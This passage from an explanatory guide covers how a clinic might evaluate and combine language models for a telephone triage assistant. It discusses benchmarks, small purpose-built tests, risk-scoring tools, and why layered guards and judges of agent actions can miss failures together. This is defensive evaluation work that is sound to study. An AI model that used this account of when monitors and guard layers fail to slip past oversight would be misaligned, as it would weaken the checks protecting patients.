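Mistral Small ranked last of the six without instructions, but when given the Nigerian instructions it tied for second. A deployer that tests a model without its own standing instructions may therefore reject a good candidate. The table also shows that one kind of test isn't enough. Under instructions that nearly stopped it from producing fraud, Mistral Small still classified almost half the genuine messages as suspicious.

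These models are old, and the researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the exact rates may not apply to a bank today. One person scored all the fraud-related replies. But the gap between 81.8% and 9.1% is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 66 messages, and a benchmark without Nigerian bank alerts could not have revealed it.

The 5,580 replies cost less than $2.50 in total API fees. This excludes labour, which included a review of every label by a specialist in Nigerian financial security. The labels needed 24 corrections, and the specialist's knowledge mattered most for genuine messages that look odd to an outsider. A clinic would likewise need a good deal of paid nurses' time, though its computing would cost almost nothing.

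### Rankings by line of work

In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia argues that a bank can't run its own tests on every new model, since each supplier must first pass security and contract checks. The paper therefore reuses 452 public benchmarks with published results for 288 models.

Hudson assigns each benchmark to one or more of 41 work activities from a US government catalogue, such as analysing data. Within each activity, it compares models in pairs on every benchmark they share, and the higher-scoring model gains rating points, as in chess. A benchmark counts for more if it still separates the best models and if many recent models, including the newest, have been tested on it. Hudson then averages the ratings for the relevant activities to rate models in 38 areas of banking, including payments, customer management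 and compliance.

The rankings differed substantially between areas, so the best model overall was not always the best for a particular job. This is a good reason to distrust a general leaderboard, but the ratings measure capability, not safety, and Hudson did not check them against real banking work. Public benchmarks covered only 24 of the 41 activities, none covered resolving conflicts, and there was little evidence on compliance.

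A deployer should check which benchmarks such a rating is based on. The rating for "assisting and caring for others", an activity that sounds relevant to a clinic, uses 21 benchmarks. They include two versions of a health test, but also general knowledge exams and a translation test. A model could therefore rate highly without having been tested on anything like a conversation with a worried caller.

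### How far public scores can narrow the choice

Public scores are good enough to rule out clearly unsuitable models. If one candidate has a "poor" grade for self-harm or adds false information to summaries three times as often as the others, the clinic can drop it without further work. It should compare only results from the same version of a benchmark and check whether the supplier's filters were switched on, since a model accessed through an API may have safeguards that a downloaded one lacks.

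Benchmark scores rarely show how good models rank against each other. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests, and doubts that the tests can still distinguish between them. Deployers may also find no test with published results for every model they are considering. Of seven leading models that Stanford HAI checked, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of nine well-known safety and responsibility benchmarks.

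Hudson recommends using public results to make a shortlist and a purpose-built test to choose from it. That seems right for the clinic too, and it reconciles the bank's worry about cost with SafeAlert's tiny bill. Writing a test for two or three models is manageable, and the clinic can run the same cases on all of them. Weighing the results against one another is a separate problem.

### Building a small test

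The clinic should begin with one risk and define what counts as a failure. If the risk is incomplete advice, a failure might be recommending home care before asking every question the nurses consider essential. To test the language model alone, the clinic gives it an accurate transcript and the right protocol passage, so that any mistake comes from the model. Tests of the assembled system come later and can't replace this one, because they make it harder to tell which component caused a mistake.

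The cases should come from real calls where patients' privacy allows it, and otherwise from nurses who answer the phone. Two nurses decide separately which questions the assistant must ask and which levels of care would be acceptable. If they disagree, the protocol may be unclear, and it's better to find that out before attributing errors to a model.

A random sample of calls would contain few emergencies, so the clinic should include extra ones and report the results for them separately. Suppose a model sends 3 of 150 emergencies to the wrong place and books urgent appointments for 30 of 150 people with minor complaints. If 2% of real calls are emergencies and the rest are minor complaints, the clinic can expect 0.4 misdirected emergencies and 196 unnecessary urgent appointments in every 1,000 calls. The clinic then has the likelihoods that Yu and colleagues ask for, and a doctor can judge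 how severe each kind of error is.

The rates of missed emergencies and false alarms both matter. An assistant that told everybody to call an ambulance would never miss an emergency. Similarly, a program that always answers "unsafe" does well on R-Judge. It helps to calculate the score of such a useless rule before looking at any model's result.

The clinic should run the test with the exact model version and standing instructions it plans to use, and run each case several times, because the same input can produce different replies. A nurse can read a few hundred replies in a day or two. A judge model is faster, but the one Yu and colleagues used in their mental-health trial agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items. The clinic could let a judge model sort the replies, provided a nurse reads every emergency.

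If the clinic rewrites its instructions after seeing the failures, it needs fresh cases to test the new wording, because that wording will have been fitted to the old ones. It should also keep the cases off the internet, where they could end up in a future model's training data.

### What a clean result shows

A model that passes every test case may still fail in use, as the earlier example of 300 guard-model drafts showed. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with passing every case.

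| Cases passed without a failure | Failure rate it could still have | Failures in 10,000 similar calls |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The limit applies to each group separately. If 30 of the clinic's 300 cases involve callers with slurred speech, who may be having a stroke, a perfect result on those 30 is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in ten for such callers. Three hundred cases made by changing the names and ages in 20 originals provide little more evidence than the originals, and running one case ten times shows only how consistent the model is on that case.

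Small samples also make it hard to choose between good models. With the Nigerian instructions, Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged 4 of SafeAlert's 66 genuine messages and Grok 3 Mini flagged 6, a difference that could easily be luck. To compare two models on the same test, the clinic should look at the cases that only one of them got right. Two equally good models would, by chance, split ten such cases at least as unevenly as eight to two about one time in nine.

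The clinic would need to test the assistant on about 3,000 emergency cases without a single failure to show that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000. That is more cases than its nurses could write, so the clinic would do better to send any call that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse.

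## Combining the evidence to rank risks and choose models

By now the clinic has a list of risks, records of where its candidate models came from, suppliers' documents, benchmark grades and the results of its own small test. This information has no common scale. For example, one language model may invent advice less often than another but come from a supplier that is vaguer about callers' data, and somebody has to decide which difference matters more.

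The fullest published design for this step is the Usage Governance Advisor, an IBM Research prototype that Daly and colleagues described in December 2024. It takes a description of the intended use and produces a recommended model and a report on its risks.

### From a description to a report

The user first describes the intended use in a few sentences. A language model then drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire, guided by a few questions with reasoned answers that Daly and colleagues put in its prompt. The questionnaire covers, for instance, what input the chosen model will receive and whether the context includes personal information. The user corrects the drafts and confirms the type of task, which is "generation" in the paper's example of a medical chatbot.

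Next, a language model uses the answers to work out which risks apply and rates each one high, medium or low. The system looks up the candidates' scores on the benchmarks relevant to those risks and the task, recommends a model and shows the user the scores it used. If a candidate has no result for a relevant risk, the system proposes running the missing test. Once the user accepts a model, the system writes a report that explains each risk, gives the test results and suggests measures. It stores the report so that whoever approves the project can see what the team knew at the time.

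The scores and other facts come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. It might link a language model to its licence, its training datasets and its result on a privacy benchmark, and link that benchmark to the risk it measures. A system in the graph can contain several models, so the clinic could record all four of its components. But the recommender scores candidate models one at a time, so the clinic would have to run it once for each component, with different risks and weights.

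Filling such a graph by hand would take too long, so a language model extracts the facts from the technical documents. Because the model will get some facts wrong, the researchers keep a second graph that links each fact to its source document, with an estimate of how reliable it is. A reviewer who doubts that a licence permits medical use can check the source.

### What the two evaluations measured

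Daly and colleagues evaluated the questionnaire and the fact extraction. To test the questionnaire, they had a language model invent 42 uses and the right answers for each, and people checked those answers. Granite 3 8B, one of IBM's smaller models, then filled in the questionnaire for each use. The table shows how often it was right.

| Kind of question | No sample answers in the prompt | With sample answers | With sample answers and a choice of suggestions |
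|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-down | 40% | 73% | 91.5% |
| Yes or no | 60% | 81% | not applicable |
| Free text | 73% | 81% | 90.5% |

The results in the last column are less impressive than they look because the model could offer up to three suggestions and count as right if one was correct, on the assumption that the user would pick that one. One of the drop-down questions has eight options. Three random guesses would include a single right answer 38% of the time, compared with 13% for one guess, so some of the rise from 73% to 91.5% comes from guessing more often. A busy practice manager who accepts the first suggestion would get accuracy closer to 73%. Errors on the yes-or-no questions could do more damage. If the model wrongly answers that the context includes no personal information, privacy may drop off the list of risks before anyone has considered it.

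To test extraction, the researchers listed by hand the facts in the model card of one IBM model that writes code, recording each fact as a link between two things, such as the model and its licence. They then compared this list with the facts that several automatic methods extracted. The best general-purpose method had an F1 score of 0.82 when a language model judged whether two facts matched. It found 88% of the facts on the list, and 77% of the facts it extracted were on the list. With exact matching, its F1 score fell to 0.25, and no general-purpose method scored above 0.40.

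Exact matching is too strict, because it treats "IBM Research, model" and "model, IBM Research" as different facts. The judge may be too lenient, since it is a small language model and nobody reported checking its verdicts. The true accuracy is probably nearer the judge's figure, but even by that figure, almost a quarter of the extracted facts were wrong or irrelevant.

A test on one card from IBM's own collection can't show how well the method would work on a hobbyist's incomplete page, or on a derivative whose licence terms are on another page. The invented uses may also be clearer than the descriptions a hurried project team would type. More importantly, neither evaluation covered the severity ratings or the recommendations. The researchers did not test whether people who use the Advisor choose safer models than people with the same documents and a spreadsheet.

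### High, medium or low

To rate a risk, the Advisor gives a language model a question and answer from the questionnaire, a description of the risk, and the average score on related evaluations. In the published example, the question is whether the training data contain personal information, the answer is yes, and the average score is 52%. The language model rates the risk medium because 52% "indicates a moderate level of risk".

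That reasoning confuses a model's score with how much harm the model could do. A model could score badly for mild swearing and well for recognising heart attacks, but missing a heart attack would still be more serious. The prompt also leaves out the intended use. The language model's reply includes a caveat that details about the context are missing and might raise the rating. A clinic using this prompt could get the same rating for its newsletter as for its triage line, unless one of the answers happened to mention the difference.

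The usual way to rank risks is to weigh the size of each harm by its likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000, which advises this. For the paper, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-point scale with a definition for each level. An event with between one and 99 casualties counts as "substantial", two levels below "catastrophic". That is reasonable for comparing dangers to the whole world, but a clinic would put a single death at the top of its scale. The paper also notes that a failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. The clinic shouldn't copy the experts' ranking, but it should define its levels before rating anything, as they did. "High" might mean that the error could contribute to a death or permanent injury, and "low" that it would waste a few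 hours of someone's time.

If the clinic has test results, it can compare risks using numbers as well as labels. The earlier invented example had 0.4 misdirected emergencies and 196 unnecessary urgent appointments in every 1,000 calls, or 490 unnecessary appointments for each misdirected emergency. The emergencies are the bigger problem if a doctor thinks one of them is worse than 490 unnecessary appointments. Most doctors would probably think so, but the answer is less obvious if the appointments use up slots that other sick people need.

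### How the Advisor scores a model

Benchmarks report refusal rates, error counts and accuracy figures, which nobody can sensibly add together. Daly and colleagues therefore convert each result to one of three numbers. They apply the same measure to a group of reference models and work out the average. A candidate gets +1 if it is above average, 0 if it is average and −1 if it is below average. The deployer's policy gives each risk a weight, and the system calculates a weighted average:

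score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Each *r* is +1, 0 or −1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The sum only makes sense if "above average" means safer than average, so a benchmark that counts failures needs its sign reversed first.

Facts such as licences get the same three numbers with different meanings: +1 for known and acceptable, 0 for unknown, and −1 for known and unacceptable. The system uses these facts to filter the candidates and leaves them out of the weighted average. The deployer decides what is acceptable. For example, the deployer might accept any licence on an approved list, or a supplier's claim that it had permission to use all of its training data, though such a claim may be false.

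The researchers don't specify how the filter handles unknown facts. The clinic can treat them like gaps in suppliers' documents, and reject a model only if the unknown fact could hide a serious harm that no test would reveal.

Suppose that two language models, A and B, have passed the filter. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Average of reference models | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
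| False statements | 5% of replies | 1.5%, so +1 | 5%, so 0 |
| Toxic language | 0.5% of replies | 0.5%, so 0 | 0.1%, so +1 |
| Privacy leaks | 2% of attempts to cause one | 6%, so −1 | 2%, so 0 |

The clinic gives false statements a weight of 0.5, toxic language 0.1 and privacy 0.4. The scores are then:

A = 0.5 × (+1) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.1

B = 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × (+1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.1

The models tie at 0.1. If someone at the clinic argues for a weight of 0.5 on privacy and 0.4 on false statements, A's score falls to −0.1, B's stays at 0.1, and B ranks higher even though neither model has changed.

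### What a total can hide

The rule recommends a model even if every candidate is unfit. B makes a false statement in one of every 20 replies, which would be alarming on a triage line, but it scores 0 because the reference models are just as bad. The result also depends on which reference models are chosen. If the clinic added several excellent ones, A's +1 for false statements could become −1 without any change in A. AILuminate's grades have a similar weakness.

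The rule also discards the size of each difference. Model A gets +1 for making 35 fewer false statements per 1,000 replies than the average model, and model B also gets +1 for making 4 fewer toxic ones.

Real results show the same problem. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that ran 46 tests on 121 language models and grouped the results under nine headings, each scored out of 100. The 15 models with the best overall scores average 72.2 for hallucination, where a higher score means fewer errors. Suppose that any score above that average earns +1 and any score below it −1. GPT-5 mini (83.9) and one version of Gemma 4 (73.2) would both get +1 despite being 10.7 points apart, while Qwen3.5 27B (71.5) would get −1 despite being only 1.7 points below Gemma 4. Treating a range of scores as "average" would reduce this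 problem, but Daly and colleagues don't suggest how wide the range should be.

More seriously, a strength can cancel out a dangerous weakness. Model A leaks private information three times as often as the average model, but its accuracy makes up for that in the total. Using the full scores instead of three numbers doesn't solve this. Deniz and colleagues also ranked the 15 models by weighted averages of their full scores, with different weights for different kinds of deployment. GPT-4o came third for healthcare, less than one point behind the winner, despite scoring only 51.4 for resisting attempts to get round its safeguards. The clinic's telephone number is public, so some callers may well try to get round the safeguards.

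The score under each heading is also an average. Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked first for healthcare, scored 80.8 under hallucination, but its scores on the seven tests behind that figure ranged from 48.1 to 97.9.

Privacy seems especially easy to overlook in a total score. Deniz and colleagues found that privacy scores had an average correlation of 0.13 (ignoring the sign) with scores under the other eight headings, so a model's general quality is a weak predictor of how it handles personal data. GPT-5 mini scored 3.8 points higher overall than GPT-4o but 21.7 points lower on privacy. A clinic that switched to it because of the higher total would not have noticed the lower privacy score. GPT-5 mini is a smaller model in its range than GPT-4o was, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the newer generation.

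### Limits and vetoes

The clinic can fix most of these problems in a spreadsheet. It should first set an absolute limit for each serious risk, before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to set the limit just above its favourite model's score. Suppose the doctors accept false statements in at most 2% of replies and leaks in at most 1% of attempts. Model A meets the first limit and fails the second, and B fails both. The clinic should therefore reject both models, although B would have ranked first under one set of weights and tied with A under the other. The clinic can then look for a third model, add protection and test again, or give up on the project.

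A limit is only useful if the test is large enough to check it. As the earlier table of clean results showed, a model that passes all 100 cases could still fail 3% of the time, so 100 cases are too few to show that a model meets a 2% limit.

Some requirements are pass/fail, and strengths elsewhere should not make up for failing them. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) gives the example of an intrusion alarm whose predictions are perfectly accurate but arrive too late to be useful. The clinic might likewise reject a language model that takes 20 seconds to answer, since callers would hang up.

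Weighted scoring can easily turn a veto into a preference by accident. *HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for choosing models on Hugging Face that treats "must-have" requirements as hard constraints. Yet in its worked example, in which a team needs a model for a clinical question-answering assistant, the required licence has a weight of 0.25 in the total. A model that failed only the licence requirement would score 0.75, even though that failure should rule it out. The example also has no criterion for safety.

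The clinic should keep its list of vetoes short, reserving them for legal bars and for harms that nobody at the clinic would defend to a patient's family. Each additional veto removes candidates, and if none are left, the staff will start making exceptions, probably for the model they already liked.

### How much the weights matter

If several models pass the limits and vetoes, the clinic can reasonably choose between them by weighting its criteria. But people can seldom justify giving a criterion a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the clinic should check whether such a change would alter the choice.

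Joonbakhsh and colleagues' tool raises and lowers the weights by 20% and reports whether the ranking changes. Take the example of A and B, leaving aside that both failed the limits. Raising the weight on false statements from 0.5 to 0.6 and rescaling all three weights to add up to 1 makes A the winner. Lowering it to 0.4 and rescaling makes B the winner, so the ranking is too fragile to rely on.

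With only two models, a little algebra gives the exact tipping point. Subtracting B's score from A's leaves the weight on false statements minus the other two weights. Since the three add up to 1, the difference is:

A − B = 2 × (weight on false statements) − 1

A therefore wins only if false statements get more than half of the total weight. Instead of picking three arbitrary decimals as weights, the deployer can ask a doctor whether false statements matter more than toxic language and privacy leaks put together.

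For longer lists of models and risks, Steinle, of the American research organisation MITRE, suggests drawing many random sets of weights and ranking first the model that wins under the most sets. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, A would win a quarter of the time and B three-quarters. But a doctor who is sure that false statements outweigh everything else should still pick A. Steinle's method allows for this by letting users concentrate the draws around their own priorities, more tightly if they are more confident.

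Deployers can also compare models without weights. In a Pareto comparison, they discard a model only if another is at least as good on every risk and better on at least one. This rule is hard to dispute, but it often doesn't settle the choice, and it would discard neither A nor B. In Steinle's experiments on two published sets of test results, it never eliminated more than half of the models. About half of the remaining models never came first under any of 100 million random sets of weights, which Steinle takes as a reason to distrust the method.

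Some models with balanced scores can never rank first on a weighted total, whatever the weights. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two risks, where 0 is worst and 1 is best. If the weights add up to 1, the third model always totals 0.4, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more. Yet a cautious clinic might prefer the third model because it is the only one that doesn't fail completely on either risk. This is another reason to apply the limits on each risk before comparing totals.

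Deniz and colleagues' results give some idea of how much weights matter in practice. They compared the 15 models under equal weights and under five other sets, including ones for healthcare, customer service and coding. Four different models came first, and on average 27% of model pairs swapped order between one set of weights and another. GPT-4o ranked first for research and 14th for coding. When they tried 10,000 random sets of weights, the four models that led under equal weights came first 82% of the time, but eight models came first at least once.

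Totals like these can separate strong candidates from weak ones, but the order among the strong ones depends heavily on the weights. If the clinic's last two candidates swap places depending on whether it uses the nurses' weights or the practice manager's, it may as well choose the cheaper one, or the one whose supplier gives longer notice before retiring a version.

### IBM's open-source successor

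IBM has released much of the software behind the Advisor as the open-source toolkit Risk Atlas Nexus, which the section on risks described as a way to produce a shortlist. The toolkit is now called AI Atlas Nexus, according to AI Alliance's *AI Atlas Nexus*, a page from an association that promotes open AI development. Anyone may use it under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus*, the project's page for version 1.2.2. The toolkit needs a language model to make its judgements, and that model can run on the user's own computer, so the clinic could describe its plans without sending them to another company.

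The toolkit still has the knowledge graph and the automatic questionnaire, and it still generates a list of risks from a described use. For each risk, a user can look up related benchmarks and measures, and an add-on runs robustness tests. But IBM's list of features includes neither a model recommender nor the scoring rule. The clinic would get a well-organised list of things to check but would have to weigh them itself, which may not be a drawback given the rule's faults.

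*AI Risk Atlas* explains that organisations can also add their own risks. The clinic could enter the nurse's worry that blocked drafts will overload the nurses' phone line, link it to the guard model, and see it again in the next project. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes AI agents that use the toolkit to find the risks of a described use and fill in questionnaires.

The toolkit's approach to severity has changed. IBM's *Risk Categorization* describes a function that sorts a use of AI into one of five classes based on the EU's AI Act, such as "prohibited", "high risk" and "limited or low risk". The class reflects the legal status of the use as a whole, so the clinic can't tell from it whether invented advice is a more serious risk than leaked records.

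The reasoning behind a risk class also needs checking, because the class alone doesn't show whether the reasoning covered the whole system. In *Risk Categorization*, a worked example for users, Salwala ran the function on a system that both assesses students and decides whether they qualify for loans. The function returned "high risk" and mentioned the loans in its description of the system, but its legal reasoning covered only the assessment of students. In its answer about a different use, the function had cited a passage that treats credit scoring as high-risk.

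There is little evidence on how well the toolkit works for its users. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, which shows interest but not accuracy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call IBM's work among the most operationally serious of the published frameworks. However, they object that it emphasises automatic detection and gives too little weight to procedures and human judgement, where they say many of the failures in their audits began. They have interests on both sides, since their firm sells audits and the toolkit includes their taxonomy, but their objection holds for failures such as a nurses' line that nobody answers at lunchtime, which software of this kind would not detect.

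### Tools from other organisations

Anyone can read the aiXamine platform's reports or submit a model for testing, and a full run usually takes one or two days. The platform would suit a clinic that wanted to compare downloadable language models under identical conditions. But all the tests are in English, so they don't measure how a model treats callers who speak other languages. The published results are from late 2025, and several of the models already have successors.

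Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, publishes Model Trust Scores. The scoring method first excludes models that fail a customer's non-negotiable requirements, such as security, and then compares the rest for a particular use. Each benchmark's weight depends on its relevance to that use. A relevance of 5 gives a weight of 1 and a relevance of 3 gives 0.25, so a highly relevant benchmark counts four times as much as a moderately relevant one.

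Where a model has no result on a benchmark, Credo AI fills the gap with a statistical estimate. It acknowledges that suppliers used to leave out unflattering results, but argues that a missing score no longer suggests a poor one, because suppliers no longer publish most of the results themselves. Estimates may be good enough for a first comparison of general ability. But where the clinic has set a limit on a risk, it should treat a missing result as missing until somebody runs the test, because a supplier could otherwise do better by withholding a poor score than by publishing it.

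HugSelect covers far more models than the other tools: 71,274, including 2,241 speech recognisers. It takes a request in ordinary language, works out the criteria and their weights, and shows which criteria contributed to each model's total. Joonbakhsh and colleagues tested it on 44 selection problems from published research, checking whether its top ten included the model that the original researchers had used. It did so in 61% of cases, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Opus and 52% for a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4. These chatbots are now old, and the model used in a paper was not necessarily the best choice, let alone the safest.

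The tool's main advantage over a chatbot is that a user can inspect and repeat its reasoning. But some of its scores come from comments on Hugging Face, Reddit and Stack Overflow, where people discuss whether a model works and how fast it runs. Of the 30,214 comments the researchers sorted by topic, ten were about safety. The clinic could use HugSelect to find speech recognisers that fit its server and have a suitable licence, then test each one on recordings of its own callers.

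## Why safe components can make an unsafe system

Suppose all four of the clinic's chosen models did well in their tests. The speech recogniser rarely mishears a word, the language model keeps to the protocol passages it receives, and the guard model catches 90% of the unsafe drafts in its supplier's test set. The guard might make the assembled assistant safer than its parts by stopping the other models' mistakes, but only if it receives the information it needs to detect them. Testing the guard alone doesn't show whether it will receive that information.

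### A missing "not"

A father says that his feverish baby is not drinking. The line crackles and the recogniser drops the "not", so the language model receives a transcript that says the baby is drinking. It drafts advice to keep the baby comfortable at home. The guard model compares this draft with the transcript and the protocol passage, and lets it through because all three agree.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the recogniser drops a "not" in 1% of 10,000 calls, and that the advice is wrong in all 100 of them. The supplier measured the guard's 90% catch rate on drafts that looked unsafe beside the accompanying text. These 100 drafts look fine beside theirs, so the guard may catch none of them, and all 100 callers may hear bad advice. If the two models failed independently, the guard would catch 90 of the errors and 10 callers would hear bad advice. A guard that caught 99% of errors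 in its own tests would lower that prediction to one caller, but all 100 might still hear bad advice.

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of this kind in software that writes doctors' notes. A speech recogniser transcribed 272 simulated consultations, and a language model turned each transcript into a structured note with a triage label. The researchers then added background noise to the same recordings and kept everything else fixed. Mild ambient noise, such as office or traffic sounds, raised the share of words the recogniser got wrong by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of unsafe notes roughly doubled, from 13.6% to 27%. In one example, the recogniser dropped the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the note recorded a symptom the patient had denied. In another, two hours of intense pain became two days.

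The triage label stayed the same in more than nine out of ten of these consultations, so someone who checked only the labels would have noticed little effect from the noise. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged which notes were unsafe, though it used reference facts that doctors had checked. The comparison between quiet and noisy versions of the same conversation is more reliable.

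The researchers also tried a guard that removed anything from the note that the transcript did not support. In the loudest ambient noise, the share of unsafe notes fell from about 40% to 33%. A guard like this can remove what the language model made up, but it cannot recognise a misheard sentence, because that sentence is in the transcript.

### Safeguards that fail together

People often justify using several layers of protection by multiplying the layers' failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which each safety technique fails one time in ten. Ten independent techniques would all fail only one time in ten billion.

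*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety practice at the Large Hadron Collider, adds a term for causes that defeat two barriers at once. The chance that both fail is then roughly:

*q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Here *q*cc is the probability of a common cause, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that each barrier fails for its own reasons. If each barrier fails one time in 100, multiplication gives one joint failure in 10,000. A common cause that occurs once in 1,000 raises this to about 11 in 10,000, of which 10 are due to the common cause. On the triage line, the dropped "not" is a common cause because it both leads to the language model's mistake and keeps the guard from detecting it.

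Adding a second guard from another supplier would not help with the dropped "not", because both guards would read the same transcript. It might help when the transcript is right and the first guard misjudges it, but probably less than the clinic would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

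*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because any two cautious forecasters will err in the same direction when something surprising happens. The evidence from programming is stronger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

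Combining different kinds of checks can work better than combining similar ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that screen the actions of AI agents. Two language-model judges together missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions as expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. A judge paired with a fixed set of text patterns missed about as many as expected. Nobody was trying to evade the checks in this experiment, so the result may not hold against an attacker.

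Choosing models that differ also seems to help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently models produce text by measuring how well their replies compress together. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The clinic would gain more by giving one of its checks access to the recording.

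### Spera's theorem

Components can also be dangerous together even when none of them makes a mistake. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a system as a set of capabilities with rules for how some capabilities produce others, and treats certain outcomes as forbidden. To find what a system can reach, an assessor starts with the capabilities it has, applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is called the closure, written cl. The system is safe, in Spera's sense, if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

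The proof needs only two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, a forbidden outcome *f*, and a rule that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together enable *f*. The closures are:

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

Each component is safe alone, but the two together can reach *f*. Checking components separately therefore can't guarantee that a combination is safe.

The clinic could create this problem by adding two useful tools. One lets callers change the phone number on a patient's file, and the other sends test results by text to the number on file. A stranger who knows a patient's name and date of birth could use both:

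| Tools the assistant has | First round adds | Second round adds | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the number on file | A stranger's number on the file | Nothing | Yes |
| Text results to the number on file | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Both | A stranger's number on the file | The stranger receives the results | No |

A reviewer who checked only whether each tool on its own could disclose test results to a stranger would approve both. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk for language models that exchange messages. Even if each model enforces its own access limits, somebody could combine the models' outputs to reconstruct protected information. The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no experiments.

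Software can compute a closure quickly, since the time grows only in proportion to the size of the system and its rules. Writing the rules is harder. The calculation will return "safe" if nobody at the clinic thinks of the trick with the phone number.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is familiar. Logicians have long known that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into harmful ones. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI systems built from separate parts and to provide methods for checking them. Spera has a provisional patent on those methods, and therefore a commercial interest in their use.

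To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of tasks that use several software tools, taken from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step depended jointly on two or more others. The share was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other, and results for two more benchmarks were still pending. But most joint dependencies are harmless, as in Spera's example of trip-booking software that needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The 42.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often combined systems cause harm, and Spera says the data don't show that any particular safety incident occurred.

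The theorem also leaves out much of what matters on a triage line. It has no error rates, so it can't represent a recogniser that drops a word in 1% of calls. Capabilities in the model only accumulate, so removing one can never make a safe system unsafe, whereas removing the guard from the triage line could.

### What goes wrong in practice

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects reports of 150 incidents in working systems with several AI components and sorts the causes into 23 failure modes in five categories. The examples in the last column of the table are invented to fit the clinic.

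| Where the failure began | Incidents | What it might look like on the triage line |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An outdated index returns the wrong protocol |
| Generation | 31 | The language model invents advice to fit an irrelevant passage |
| Outside tools | 29 | A slow appointment system leaves callers in silence |
| Coordination between components | 28 | The software retries a failed step for ever |
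| Data formats | 24 | A temperature of 38.5 arrives as 385 |

In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new retrieval model, but the software that processed users' questions still used the old one, so the numbers for questions and documents no longer matched properly. For nine days, until a user complained, the system returned mostly irrelevant documents and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. The clinic could make the same mistake by updating its retrieval model without recomputing the numbers for its protocols.

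Failures like this, in which the system passes its routine checks but gives bad answers, made up 51% of the incidents. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Routine checks usually test whether each component is running and how fast it responds, so a retriever that quickly returns the wrong protocol passes.

The collection is a useful list of problems to look for, but a poor guide to how common they are. Ninety-seven of the incidents came from the public issue trackers and incident reports of 12 open-source projects. The other 53 were anonymised reports from a small number of organisations. Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or triggered an alert to staff. These rules exclude failures of single models, so the data can't be used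 to estimate what share of all AI failures arise from interactions between components. They also exclude problems that nobody noticed or explained, which may be the most worrying ones for a clinic.

At least one example is doubtful as described. Paul and Nandy attribute an integration failure to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but the two programming languages involved store both values as the same number in their standard format. The taxonomy also covers how systems broke but not how badly anyone was hurt, so a clinic can't use it to decide which failures are most serious.

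### The same models in a different order

Rearranging a system's components can change its result even if the components stay the same. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had copies of one language model play four roles in deciding on loans: a risk manager, a data scientist, a regulator and a consumer advocate. The roles took turns considering 5,760 invented applications, and each role could read what the earlier ones had written. The researchers changed only the order of the roles, keeping the model, instructions and applications fixed.

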